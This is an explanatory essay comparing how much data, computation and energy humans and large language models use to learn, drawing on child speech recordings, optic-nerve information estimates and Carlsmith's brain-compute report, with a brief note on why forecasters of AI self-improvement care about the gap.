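# Human and machine learning efficiency, and what the gap implies for AI self-improvement

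## What is being compared

A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on text until it can answer questions, hold a conversation and write software. People also learn language from examples, but they seem to need far fewer. The two can be compared by how much data they need to learn (what they must read or hear) and how much computation (arithmetic, or whatever the brain does in its place).

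Leading AI models train on far more text than a person takes in. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million words by adulthood. It puts the models' training text at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and averages about three quarters of an English word. If we ignore that difference and count each token as a word, 10 trillion tokens is about fifty thousand times the person's total, and 100 trillion is about half a million times. The person can still hold down a job and learn a new one, but the model can answer questions in more fields than any one person could study, so it isn't obvious that the two have learned the same things from their data.

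Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little computation it needs, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). Comparing two learners means dividing the amount of data or computation one needs by the amount the other needs. Calculating this ratio requires fixing the level of performance, the unit of data, and the prior, which is what each learner assumes or knows before it sees the data being counted.

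### Performance, prior and unit

Language models train mainly to predict the next token, a task people are bad at. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people guess each successive token of web text before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), got 56%, and a model more than a thousand times smaller beat every participant. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from tokens that split words in odd places, since it narrowed considerably when the researchers kept only whole-word tokens. The models also did better in a second experiment, in which people judged which of two candidate tokens was more likely, but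 it used only 120 prompts.

Nobody knows how well people could predict the next token after a childhood of practice instead of five hours. But there may be no amount of text that would bring a person up to GPT-3's accuracy, in which case humans have no advantage on this measure. They do have one on measures such as talking sensibly or doing office work, which are much harder to quantify.

Counting prior experience can reverse a comparison of sample efficiency. Suppose that Anna has never played cards and that Ben has played 1,000 hands of other rummy games. Both take up gin rummy and play until they can win half their hands against a certain club player. Anna needs 200 hands and Ben needs 20, so Ben looks ten times as sample-efficient. But if his earlier hands count, his total is 1,020, which makes Anna about five times as efficient. Both counts are correct, and the choice between them depends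 on the purpose. A captain who needs a partner next month should care about the 20 hands. Someone who wants to know which of them learns better should probably care about the 1,020, while allowing that many of Ben's earlier hands taught him nothing about gin rummy.

Language models, too, look very inefficient if their training text counts as data, but respectable if it counts as prior. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, acknowledges that the model sees much more text in training than a person sees in a lifetime. Yet GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters (in-context learning), and the paper calls this a step towards human sample efficiency. The paper leaves open how much GPT-3 learns from the prompt, since it may only recognise a task that it met in training. Unscrambling letters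 or using an invented word is probably new to the model, but it must have met translation before. A similar doubt applies to an adult who learns from a few examples, because they also draw on two decades of experience and whatever evolution built in.

The size of the gap also depends on how data is counted. The choice between words and tokens hardly matters next to a factor of fifty thousand. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens a word, while other researchers assume two. Which experience counts as data matters more. Patel's site roughly estimates a childhood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens if sight and the other senses are included, which would shrink the gap at least fiftyfold. A model may also make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one exercise,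 and one can count the exercise or the attempts. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, treats every comparison of human and machine token counts as illustrative and good only to an order of magnitude, because web text is not the speech that adults address to children and because children also see, touch and answer back. That seems about right, so a claimed threefold gap means little here, though a ten-thousandfold gap is probably meaningful.

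### Intelligence as efficiency

The machine-learning researcher François Chollet made these conditions part of a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data. Intelligence, on his account, is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to new situations. In plainer words it is "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". Schematically, each task contributes

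skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over the tasks, weighted by how much one values each.

Both terms in the denominator are amounts of information rather than numbers of words. Chollet starts from the shortest program that would solve the task to the required level. The prior is the share of that program that the system already supplies before training. Experience is the relevant information that each training step offers and the system does not yet have, summed over all steps. Noise and repetition of what the system has already absorbed add nothing to this total, but slow absorption increases it. If a fast learner needs ten lessons and a slow one needs a hundred of the same kind, all hundred count for the slow learner. Ben's 1,000 hands would count only to the extent that they are relevant to gin rummy.

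Under these definitions, if a learner retains all the relevant information it encounters and reaches the full solution, its priors and experience add up to about one, regardless of how much each contributes. The sum rises only when the learner has to encounter the same information again. A model that reads trillions of tokens therefore does badly on this measure to the extent that it needs relevant information repeated, and the number of tokens alone doesn't determine its score.

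Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. For a rougher comparison in practice, Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar priors and tasks that both can learn, setting a threshold of skill, and seeing which system reaches it with less experience. People and language models can learn many of the same tasks, but nobody has defined a sense in which their priors are similar, and this causes most of the difficulty in comparing them.

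Comparing learners requires only Chollet's way of measuring how efficiently they acquire skills, not agreement that this efficiency is what intelligence is. Chollet does not offer his definition as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to such efficiency, but grants that the efficiency is one manifestation of it.

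### How developers make a language model

Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. For a neural network, the learner is the training procedure and the product is the finished network, with frozen parameters. This distinction fits language models well but brains rather badly.

A model begins with random parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it works through a large body of text. At each position, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would have made the token that actually follows more probable, and shifts the parameters slightly in that direction. This process repeats trillions of times in the largest runs.

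In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes this as using computation to manufacture data, because the model learns to predict the good attempts much as it learned to predict web text. The method works only if the model already has some chance of success, which the essay gives as the reason AI companies buy so many demonstrations from human experts.

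Finally, people use the model, and its parameters stay fixed. It can learn from the prompt within a conversation, but the conversation changes the parameters only if developers later train on it. Children's learning isn't divided into stages like these. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) contrasts text completion and artificial rewards with a child's constant interaction with other speakers, and concludes that language models are for now a poor model of human language.

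The computation that training takes follows from a simple count, which Kaplan and colleagues set out. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP per parameter. Calculating the adjustments takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Hence the rule

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This rule leaves out the computation needed to relate distant tokens to one another, which was small in the models of 2020 and grows with the length of text a model handles at once. If a network activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. In reinforcement learning, attempts that developers generate and throw away also use computation without adding to the tokens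 trained on.

The rule also shows why sample efficiency can rise while compute efficiency falls. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given level of performance from fewer tokens, but each token takes more compute. If, for illustration, a model ten times larger needs a third of the text, sample efficiency triples, but training compute also more than triples. A brain has no agreed parameter count or token count to put into the formula, so estimates of its lifetime compute, the FLOP equivalent of its activity from birth to a given age, have to come from neuroscience.

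Better methods achieve the same performance with less computation. This improvement is usually expressed as effective compute, which *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* applies the same idea to single techniques, so a gain of 2 means the same prediction error for half the computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months. It divided the gain into effective parameters and effective data, whose growth rates add up because training compute is proportional to their product. The newer Epoch AI essay on software progress gives a best guess that compute efficiency grows tenfold a year, with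 an 80% range from 2 to 50, and suggests that much of this probably comes from better data.

An efficiency ratio also depends on the scale at which it is measured, whether the comparison is between two machines or between a machine and a person. The Epoch AI essay cites experiments in which the transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

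### Energy, and the cost of use

The brain runs on about 20 watts. This is evidence about its energy efficiency, though writers often cite it as proof that the brain learns more efficiently than a computer. Energy efficiency is how little energy a system uses for a given piece of work, and it depends on the hardware. A better chip can carry out the same training run, with the same number of FLOPs, on less electricity without changing sample efficiency or compute efficiency.

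The brain's energy advantage over trained models may already be gone. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, divides the brain's 20 watts by a speaking rate of 200 words a minute and gets 6 joules a word. Twelve language models on current chips used less than that per word. The chips process many requests together, so the requests share the energy needed to move the parameters through memory. A brain can't save energy this way because it attends to one conversation at a time. Training a large model, however, can take much more energy than a person uses while growing up. Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy of 25 years of human life (about 22 megawatt-hours, at 100 watts for the whole body) with that of training a model of 10 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. *A Parallel Alternative for Energy-Efficient Neural Network Training and Inferencing* (2025) repeats a reported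 figure of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, nearly sixty times as much.

Training and use should be counted separately, in both FLOP and joules. Kaplan and colleagues count 6 FLOP per parameter for each token in training and 2 for each token in use, so use overtakes pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on. Developers train a model once and can then run any number of copies. A brain learns while it works, so it has no separate training phase, and it can pass on what it has learned only by teaching.

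### Why forecasters care about the gap

People who try to predict the course of AI draw different conclusions from the gap in learning efficiency. Some expect rapid improvement, because the brain is evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, and AI systems that do AI research might find out how to achieve it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, uses human learning as one guide to how far AI software is from its limits. (A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress that AI systems bring about by improving algorithms and data, with the stock of chips roughly fixed.) Others expect the gap to slow progress, because a system that needs vast numbers of examples for each skill may be least useful where examples are scarce, as they are in research. A third group thinks the gap hardly matters. As Patel's site presents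 their case, it would be impractical to train a person who had to read every public code repository before writing a decent program, but a company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

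## The data a person receives before adulthood

The estimate of 200 million words by adulthood depends on a guess about how many words a person encounters per hour. Researchers have measured this rate in small children, but estimating the total for all of childhood requires extrapolation.

### Words heard and read

Between 2006 and 2009, researchers paid 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area to record a child aged 2 months to 4 years for a whole day about once a month. Each child wore a small recorder in a front pocket from waking until the recorder filled up. Software sorted the sound into adult speech, the child's own voice, other children, television, noise and silence, and estimated how many words the adults had spoken. After discarding short and faulty recordings, the researchers had 3,213 twelve-hour days of sound.

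On average, adults spoke about 12,300 words a day near enough for the children to hear. They talked somewhat more around babies under five months, but after that the number didn't depend on age. The software didn't count speech that overlapped with other sounds, but on 70 hours of recordings that people had also transcribed, its word count was only 2% too low on average.

At 12,300 words a day, a child hears about 4.5 million words a year and 18 million by age four. If the rate never changed, the total would be 58 million by age 13 and 81 million by 18. Most people probably encounter more than that, because the count leaves out television, other children and anything outside the twelve hours, and it ends before children go to school or learn to read. But it also includes every adult word loud enough to register, even if nobody was talking to the child. When researchers coded similar recordings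 of 29 Spanish-learning toddlers, children who were spoken to more had larger vocabularies, but children who overheard more speech did not. If small children learn little from overheard speech, the useful total is well below the recorded one.

Some families also talk much more than others. Children whose mothers had a college degree heard 24% more words a day than other children, but the differences between individual families were far larger. The most talkative 2% of parents spoke about 20,500 more words in a 14-hour day than the quietest 2%, or 30 million more over four years.

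The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates upper and lower bounds. He assumes that a child surrounded by talk hears a million words a month, or 60 million by age 5 and about 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week adds some 10 million words a year, so such a child who also reads a lot might reach 400 million by 20. He assumes that a child who hears little talk gets 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age 5 and, without any reading, 30 million by 20. The Denver average, about 370,000 a month, lies between the two. The amount of talk around a child therefore changes the total by a factor of ten, and reading can roughly double the upper bound.

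*The data black hole at the center of AI* uses a figure of 2,000 words an hour, which comes to 210 million words over eighteen years at sixteen waking hours a day. That hourly rate is about twice the rate in the Denver recordings, which seems too high for a toddler but reasonable for a teenager who reads and goes to school.

Some higher figures are hard to believe. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the Denver recordings to between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13. Multiplying the Denver daily average over 13 years gives 58 million, so even the bottom of this range must include reading, school or media. The top would require 210,000 words a day, or sixteen hours of nonstop talking at 220 words a minute. BabyLM, a competition for language models trained on child-sized amounts of text, uses the round figure of 100 million words by age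 13, which looks about right. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay hosted by Wellesley College's computer science department, reaches 105 million by age four by assuming 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day. The essay calls this rate, which is six times the Denver average, ludicrously high, but uses it to show that even a child who heard that much would have received far fewer words than a language model.

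### The ratio to published training sets

Frank's figures for language models are now out of date. In 2023 he cited 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, 1 trillion for Chinchilla and, from a leak, 3.6 trillion for one company's model. A LessWrong essay that argues partly against the views of the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes lists later figures: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. These are open models, which anyone can download, released in 2024 and 2025. As Frank noted, many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so the larger numbers quoted for the leading closed models are estimates.

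At three quarters of a word per token, 15 to 40 trillion tokens is about 11 to 30 trillion words. That is 54,000 to 143,000 times as much text as a person who has encountered 210 million words has received, a gap of about 10⁵. The table divides the largest published training set, Llama 4 Scout's, by each human estimate.

| Estimate | Age | Words | Llama 4 Scout's training set is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
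| Frank, little talk | 5 | 6 million | 5,000,000 times |
| Frank, much talk | 5 | 60 million | 500,000 times |
| Denver average, extended | 13 | 58 million | 520,000 times |
| BabyLM | 13 | 100 million | 300,000 times |
| *The data black hole at the center of AI* | 18 | 210 million | 140,000 times |
| Frank, little talk, no reading | 20 | 30 million | 1,000,000 times |
| Frank, much talk and reading | 20 | 400 million | 75,000 times |

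*The data black hole at the center of AI* calls the difference "close to a million fold". If a person receives 200 million words, that ratio requires a training set of nearly 200 trillion tokens, with each token counted as a word. Leading models may well train on that much, since the essay's range goes up to hundreds of trillions, but no published training set is close to that size. Among the adults in the table, the ratio reaches a million only for someone who grew up hearing very little talk and never read.

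These ratios compare how much text people and models received, not how much they needed. Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, with three for the most literate adults. For those adults the gap is now more than four orders, because developers use about ten times as much text as they did in 2023. If the ratio measured sample efficiency, models would have become ten times worse at learning in the years in which they improved most. Developers added text because it was available and made the models better. Similarly, an 18-year-old didn't need 210 million words to learn to talk. A five-year-old can hold a conversation and, as Frank points out, even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. The ratios also don't measure what models can achieve with as much text as a child receives.

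### What the eyes deliver

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, thinks that counting words misses most of what a child learns from. His argument, as Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, notes it down, starts from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres per eye. He assumes that each carries 10 bytes a second and that a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four:

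16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

This is 1.15 petabytes, or 1,150 terabytes. For the language model, he assumes 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes of text. Two bytes are enough to number every entry in a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. The four-year-old has therefore received more than fifty times as much data as the model.

The 10-byte figure is the weak point. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed films of natural scenes to guinea-pig retinas, 60 to 100 times each, and recorded the electrical pulses of the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. A cell transmits information to the extent that its pulses vary with the scene but stay the same each time that scene is repeated. The researchers therefore estimated the total variation in the pulses and subtracted the variation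 between repeats, which is noise. The averages for the seven cell types they studied ranged from 6 to 13 bits a second per cell.

The roughly 100,000 fibres in a guinea pig's optic nerve together carry about 875,000 bits a second. The human retina has about ten times as many ganglion cells, which gives roughly 10 million bits a second, as Live Science reported at the time. LeCun's figure of 10 million a second is therefore about right if the unit is bits, but eight times too high if it is bytes. Even 10 million bits may be too high, because Koch and colleagues treated each cell as an independent channel, and cells with overlapping views send some of the same information. The human estimate also assumes that human cells transmit at similar rates to guinea pig cells.

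The LessWrong essay redoes LeCun's calculation with 10 bits per second per fibre. It also counts the two eyes as 1.2 eyes' worth of information instead of two, because they see much the same scene, which gives 12 million bits per second. Over 200 million waking seconds, roughly the first twelve years of life, a child's eyes would deliver about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes.

The essay then updates the model's training data to 40 trillion tokens. At 2 bytes a token, this is 80 terabytes, about a quarter of what the 12-year-old has seen. But 2 bytes is the storage a token takes up, and a token carries less information than that because much of any text is predictable from what comes before it. If English carries about 1 bit of information per character and a token has four characters, a token carries 4 bits, and the child's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as the text.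 This comparison is fairer because Koch and colleagues measured information rather than storage. Under LeCun's original assumptions for both the child and the model, the 12-year-old would have received 170 times as much data.

The same correction puts a four-year-old at about 86 terabytes, close to the storage size of the 40 trillion tokens. LeCun now seems to claim no more than this. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his estimate that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes (100 terabytes) and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much by sight, which is a tenth of his earlier figure for the child.

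*On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a blog post, instead calculates how fast a child would have to receive information to match a given model's training data by age three. For an early Llama model with 65 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the required rate is about 474,000 bits a second, and the eyes deliver about 25 times that. Matching 40 trillion tokens would require 13.5 million bits a second, slightly more than the corrected figure for both eyes. Growth in training sets has thus already eliminated the three-year-old's lead in data, at least if text is measured by its storage size.

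### Where to measure

*Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a forum post, estimates visual data at the eye's 130 million light-sensitive cells rather than at the optic nerve. At 10 bits a second each, these cells produce 1.3 billion bits a second, or 153 petabytes in 30 years. Commenters objected that nearly all of this data never leaves the eye, since the optic nerve carries only 1 to 10 million bits a second. The post's author then recalculated for vision alone, using 10 million bits a second and excluding sleep, and the 30-year total fell to about 0.78 petabytes, or 157 trillion tokens at five bytes a token.

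*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from all the senses combined by adulthood, about a thousand times fewer than the higher estimate. The two estimates use different definitions of a visual token. Over eighteen years of waking life, the lower estimate works out to between about 26 and a couple of thousand tokens a second. At 2 bytes a token, the optic nerve's 10 million bits a second would be 625,000 tokens a second. The lower estimate is only plausible if each token represents a large piece of a scene that the brain has already compressed.

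*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, contrasts the roughly 10⁹ bits a second that reach a person's senses with the roughly 10 bits a second in their behaviour. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains how Zheng and Meister get the lower figure. For any task, they measure how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes per second. For typing, this depends on how many characters the person types and how unpredictable they are. The choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the person hits it doesn't. Tasks that test movement, perception and memory give about the same rate.

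Over the waking hours of eighteen years, 10⁹ bits a second would add up to more than 2,000 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text, and 10 bits a second to about a forty-thousandth of it. Neither rate measures learning. Ten bits a second is probably too low an estimate of what people take in, because they may learn a good deal that no single task brings out, such as how water moves or what a worried face looks like. The brain can't learn from a signal that the eye discards, so 10⁹ is certainly too high.

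### Whether sensory data should count

The usual objection to LeCun is that most of what people see is repetitive. He replies, according to Le's notes, that self-supervised learning needs repetition. In self-supervised learning, a system predicts part of its input from the rest, as a language model predicts the next token, and it couldn't learn to do this if the parts had nothing in common. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* agrees and adds that web text is also repetitive, since people write about the same few subjects every day.

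A learner seems able to use repetitive data, but that doesn't make every bit of it worth counting. At 12 million bits a second, the eyes send nearly 40 times as much information during an hour of looking out of a car window as there is in all the words a person meets by adulthood, assuming text carries one bit per character. Yet nobody thinks the hour teaches more than the words. Chollet's measure of experience leaves out repetition, so it would exclude most of what the eyes send and much of the web text. No one knows how much of either would remain.

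People blind from birth offer a more direct test. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, Byrnes says that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. Yet he says that people who are blind from birth, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that require a sense they lack. *The data black hole at the center of AI* makes the same argument and concludes that human intelligence does not come from billions of sensory tokens.

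If Byrnes's percentages are right, a blind child receives about 3 terabytes by age 12 instead of 300. That is about a seventh of the information in 40 trillion tokens, so the model has received more than the child. But Byrnes gives the percentages from memory and calls the method of counting controversial. The LessWrong essay includes a guess that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own movements might together supply as much data as vision, in which case a blind child would receive half as much as a sighted child and still far more than the model. The forum post's count of receptors gives touch about 3% as much data as sight. So nobody has a good estimate of how much data a blind child's senses deliver.

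People who think sensory data matters can point out that blind children still have touch and movement. A blind child picks things up, drops them and climbs on them, which may teach the same facts about objects and space that other children learn largely by looking. Each sense could therefore matter a great deal even though a child can do without any one of them. No person has ever grown up on text alone, so no human case is comparable to a model trained only on text.

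This reply justifies counting sensory data, but not LeCun's full figure. If touch can substitute for sight, a child needs far less than 300 terabytes of vision, and counting all of it makes people look less efficient than they are. Leaving out the senses makes people look more efficient than they are, though blind people's success can't establish by how much. Neither Byrnes nor *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites any study of how people born both deaf and blind develop, so that part of the argument needs better support.

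*The data black hole at the center of AI* also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent. The low word count is doubtful for a deaf child with fluent signers at home, who sees conversation all day much as other children hear it. It is more plausible for a child with no fluent signers around, but Frank's lower bound already shows that a person can manage with 30 million words.

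Byrnes also argues that if the comparison counts what people see, it should count the images that leading models train on. He doesn't know how many bytes those would add, but he guesses a lot. Adding 220 terabytes of images to the 80 terabytes of text would be enough to close the roughly fourfold gap between a model and a sighted 12-year-old.

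## The computation a brain performs before adulthood

Researchers estimate the speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), that a computer would need to do what the brain does, then multiply it by the number of seconds in a childhood. They can't count the brain's FLOP directly, as they can count the words around a child, because neurons don't work by adding and multiplying stored numbers.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate the speed. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He thinks it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. The method he trusts most gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a range he finds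 plausible. He warns that these calculations are rough and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on them.

### Enough, but not equivalent

Carlsmith avoids the common practice of calling such a figure the brain's "equivalent" in computing power, and explains why with an analogy. Suppose the only bridge across a river is made of steel, and someone wants to build another out of brick. An engineer could work out a number of bricks that would certainly be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. Nobody can say how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge without first saying what the comparison is for.

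For the brain, "equivalent" could mean the least FLOP/s that would match its performance by any method, which nobody can find by studying the brain alone. It could mean the least for a machine that also works the way a brain does, but that depends on how closely the machine must resemble the brain. Or it could mean the least for a machine that engineers could find a way to build, which depends on how capable the engineers are.

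Lifetime compute based on Carlsmith's estimate is therefore the computation that would be enough to run a substitute for the brain from birth to a given age, using software that nobody has. The minimum needed may be much lower. The estimate covers learning, because Carlsmith requires the substitute to learn new tasks as well as a brain does, so comparing it with a model's training compute is reasonable. The estimate excludes evolution, which some forecasters count as an earlier and far larger round of training.

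### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on modelling the brain's mechanisms. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre that branches to many other neurons. At each junction, or synapse, the spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Processes inside a cell affect behaviour only if they change the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can ignore most of the chemistry.

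The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumes that neurons average 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Many older estimates use 10 or even 100, but the brain probably doesn't have enough energy for rates that high. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

If each spike costs between 1 and 100 FLOP at each synapse it reaches, the total is

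10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One FLOP is enough if a spike simply adds a fixed amount to the receiving cell's voltage. The upper figure of 100 allows for complications, such as a spike's effect building up and fading over about 20 milliseconds.

A simulation also has to calculate whether each neuron's inputs make it fire. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the simulation may have to repeat this calculation every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives. With the simple rule that artificial neural networks use, this step would take about 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. With the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, it would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith thinks the model is more detailed than necessary. He is less sure how much computation learning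 requires, but guesses that it fits into the same range because many of the processes involved are slow.

Carlsmith lists nine earlier estimates, published between 1989 and 2017, that also multiply synapses by firing rates, and they run from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷. They differ mainly in the values they assume for those two numbers, so if the approach is wrong, all of them are wrong. No one has confirmed the approach on a complete nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions, and computing power wasn't the main obstacle.

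### Checks from vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith's other three methods either don't count spikes or use the count differently. One compares a part of the brain with a program that does a similar job, another starts from the physical limits on computing with the brain's energy supply, and the third starts from how fast the brain moves information. The table shows each method's estimate.

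| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, as a detector of edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, from an image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy limit | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication, compared with one chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
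| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The lower retina estimate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He assumed that for each of the million fibres in the optic nerve, the retina checks for edges and motion ten times a second, at 100 calculations a check. That makes 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight, energy use or synapses. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as predicting where a moving object is going and signalling that an expected flash hasn't come. Neural networks that predict the retina's spikes need at least ten thousand times as much computation as he estimated. They may use more than necessary, though, because their designers wanted accurate predictions and had no need to minimise computation.

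Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's summary of his work, compares the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, to a program that sorts pictures into categories. The program uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, which is about as fast as people can recognise images. To scale this up, Carlsmith has to guess what share of the brain does comparable work and how much more computation the program would need to match human vision. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and together they account for the width of the range.

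The energy limit is based on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased a single bit, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with current designs for multiplier circuits. The limit isn't strict, because a computation can in theory erase very few bits. But several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain stays far below it, since living cells spend most of their energy on things other than erasing bits.

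A computer gains little from faster arithmetic if it can't move the results to where they are needed, so the brain's internal traffic is a clue to its computing power. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought this traffic was comparable to or lower than that of a V100, a graphics chip of the time. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, instead takes the ratio of computing power to communication in a few existing computers and applies it to the brain. The result is at least a hundred times higher than the figure from the chip comparison. Carlsmith vetted neither estimate. All these ranges are so wide that their overlap with 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ only weakly supports that range.

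### The case for less

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound" on the compute needed to run an AI as capable as a brilliant scientist. He uses Carlsmith's count, but thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵ and that neurons fire closer to 0.1 times a second than to once. He also allows one FLOP per spike at each synapse. These choices already bring the total down to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

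Byrnes calls the bound conservative because he expects a well-designed program to need much less computation. Such a program could do a calculation directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. He gives the example of a programmer who struggled to make a perfect software copy of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz, run at full speed on a PC a thousand times as fast. Imperfect copies had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes would therefore cut the brain's figure by something like a factor of 100, though he says he offers no justification for that number.

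That discount makes sense for predicting how much compute a future AI will need, but not for comparing two learners. A language model's training compute includes operations that a better program would have saved, so the brain's total should include such operations too. His lower count of synapses and spikes is relevant to both the prediction and the comparison.

Byrnes also gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming graphics card from 2023 would be enough to run such an AI. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepts 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second as the better estimate, but points out that this activity is sparse, with most synapses idle at any moment. A graphics card reaches its rated speed only on dense blocks of numbers. This is a good reason to doubt that the card would be enough, but it doesn't change the estimate of the brain's computation.

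### The case for more

Some much higher estimates are for copying a brain in detail. AI Impacts reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the three levels of detail that participants in a workshop on brain emulation found most plausible. Such a copy may include much detail that isn't needed to perform the same tasks.

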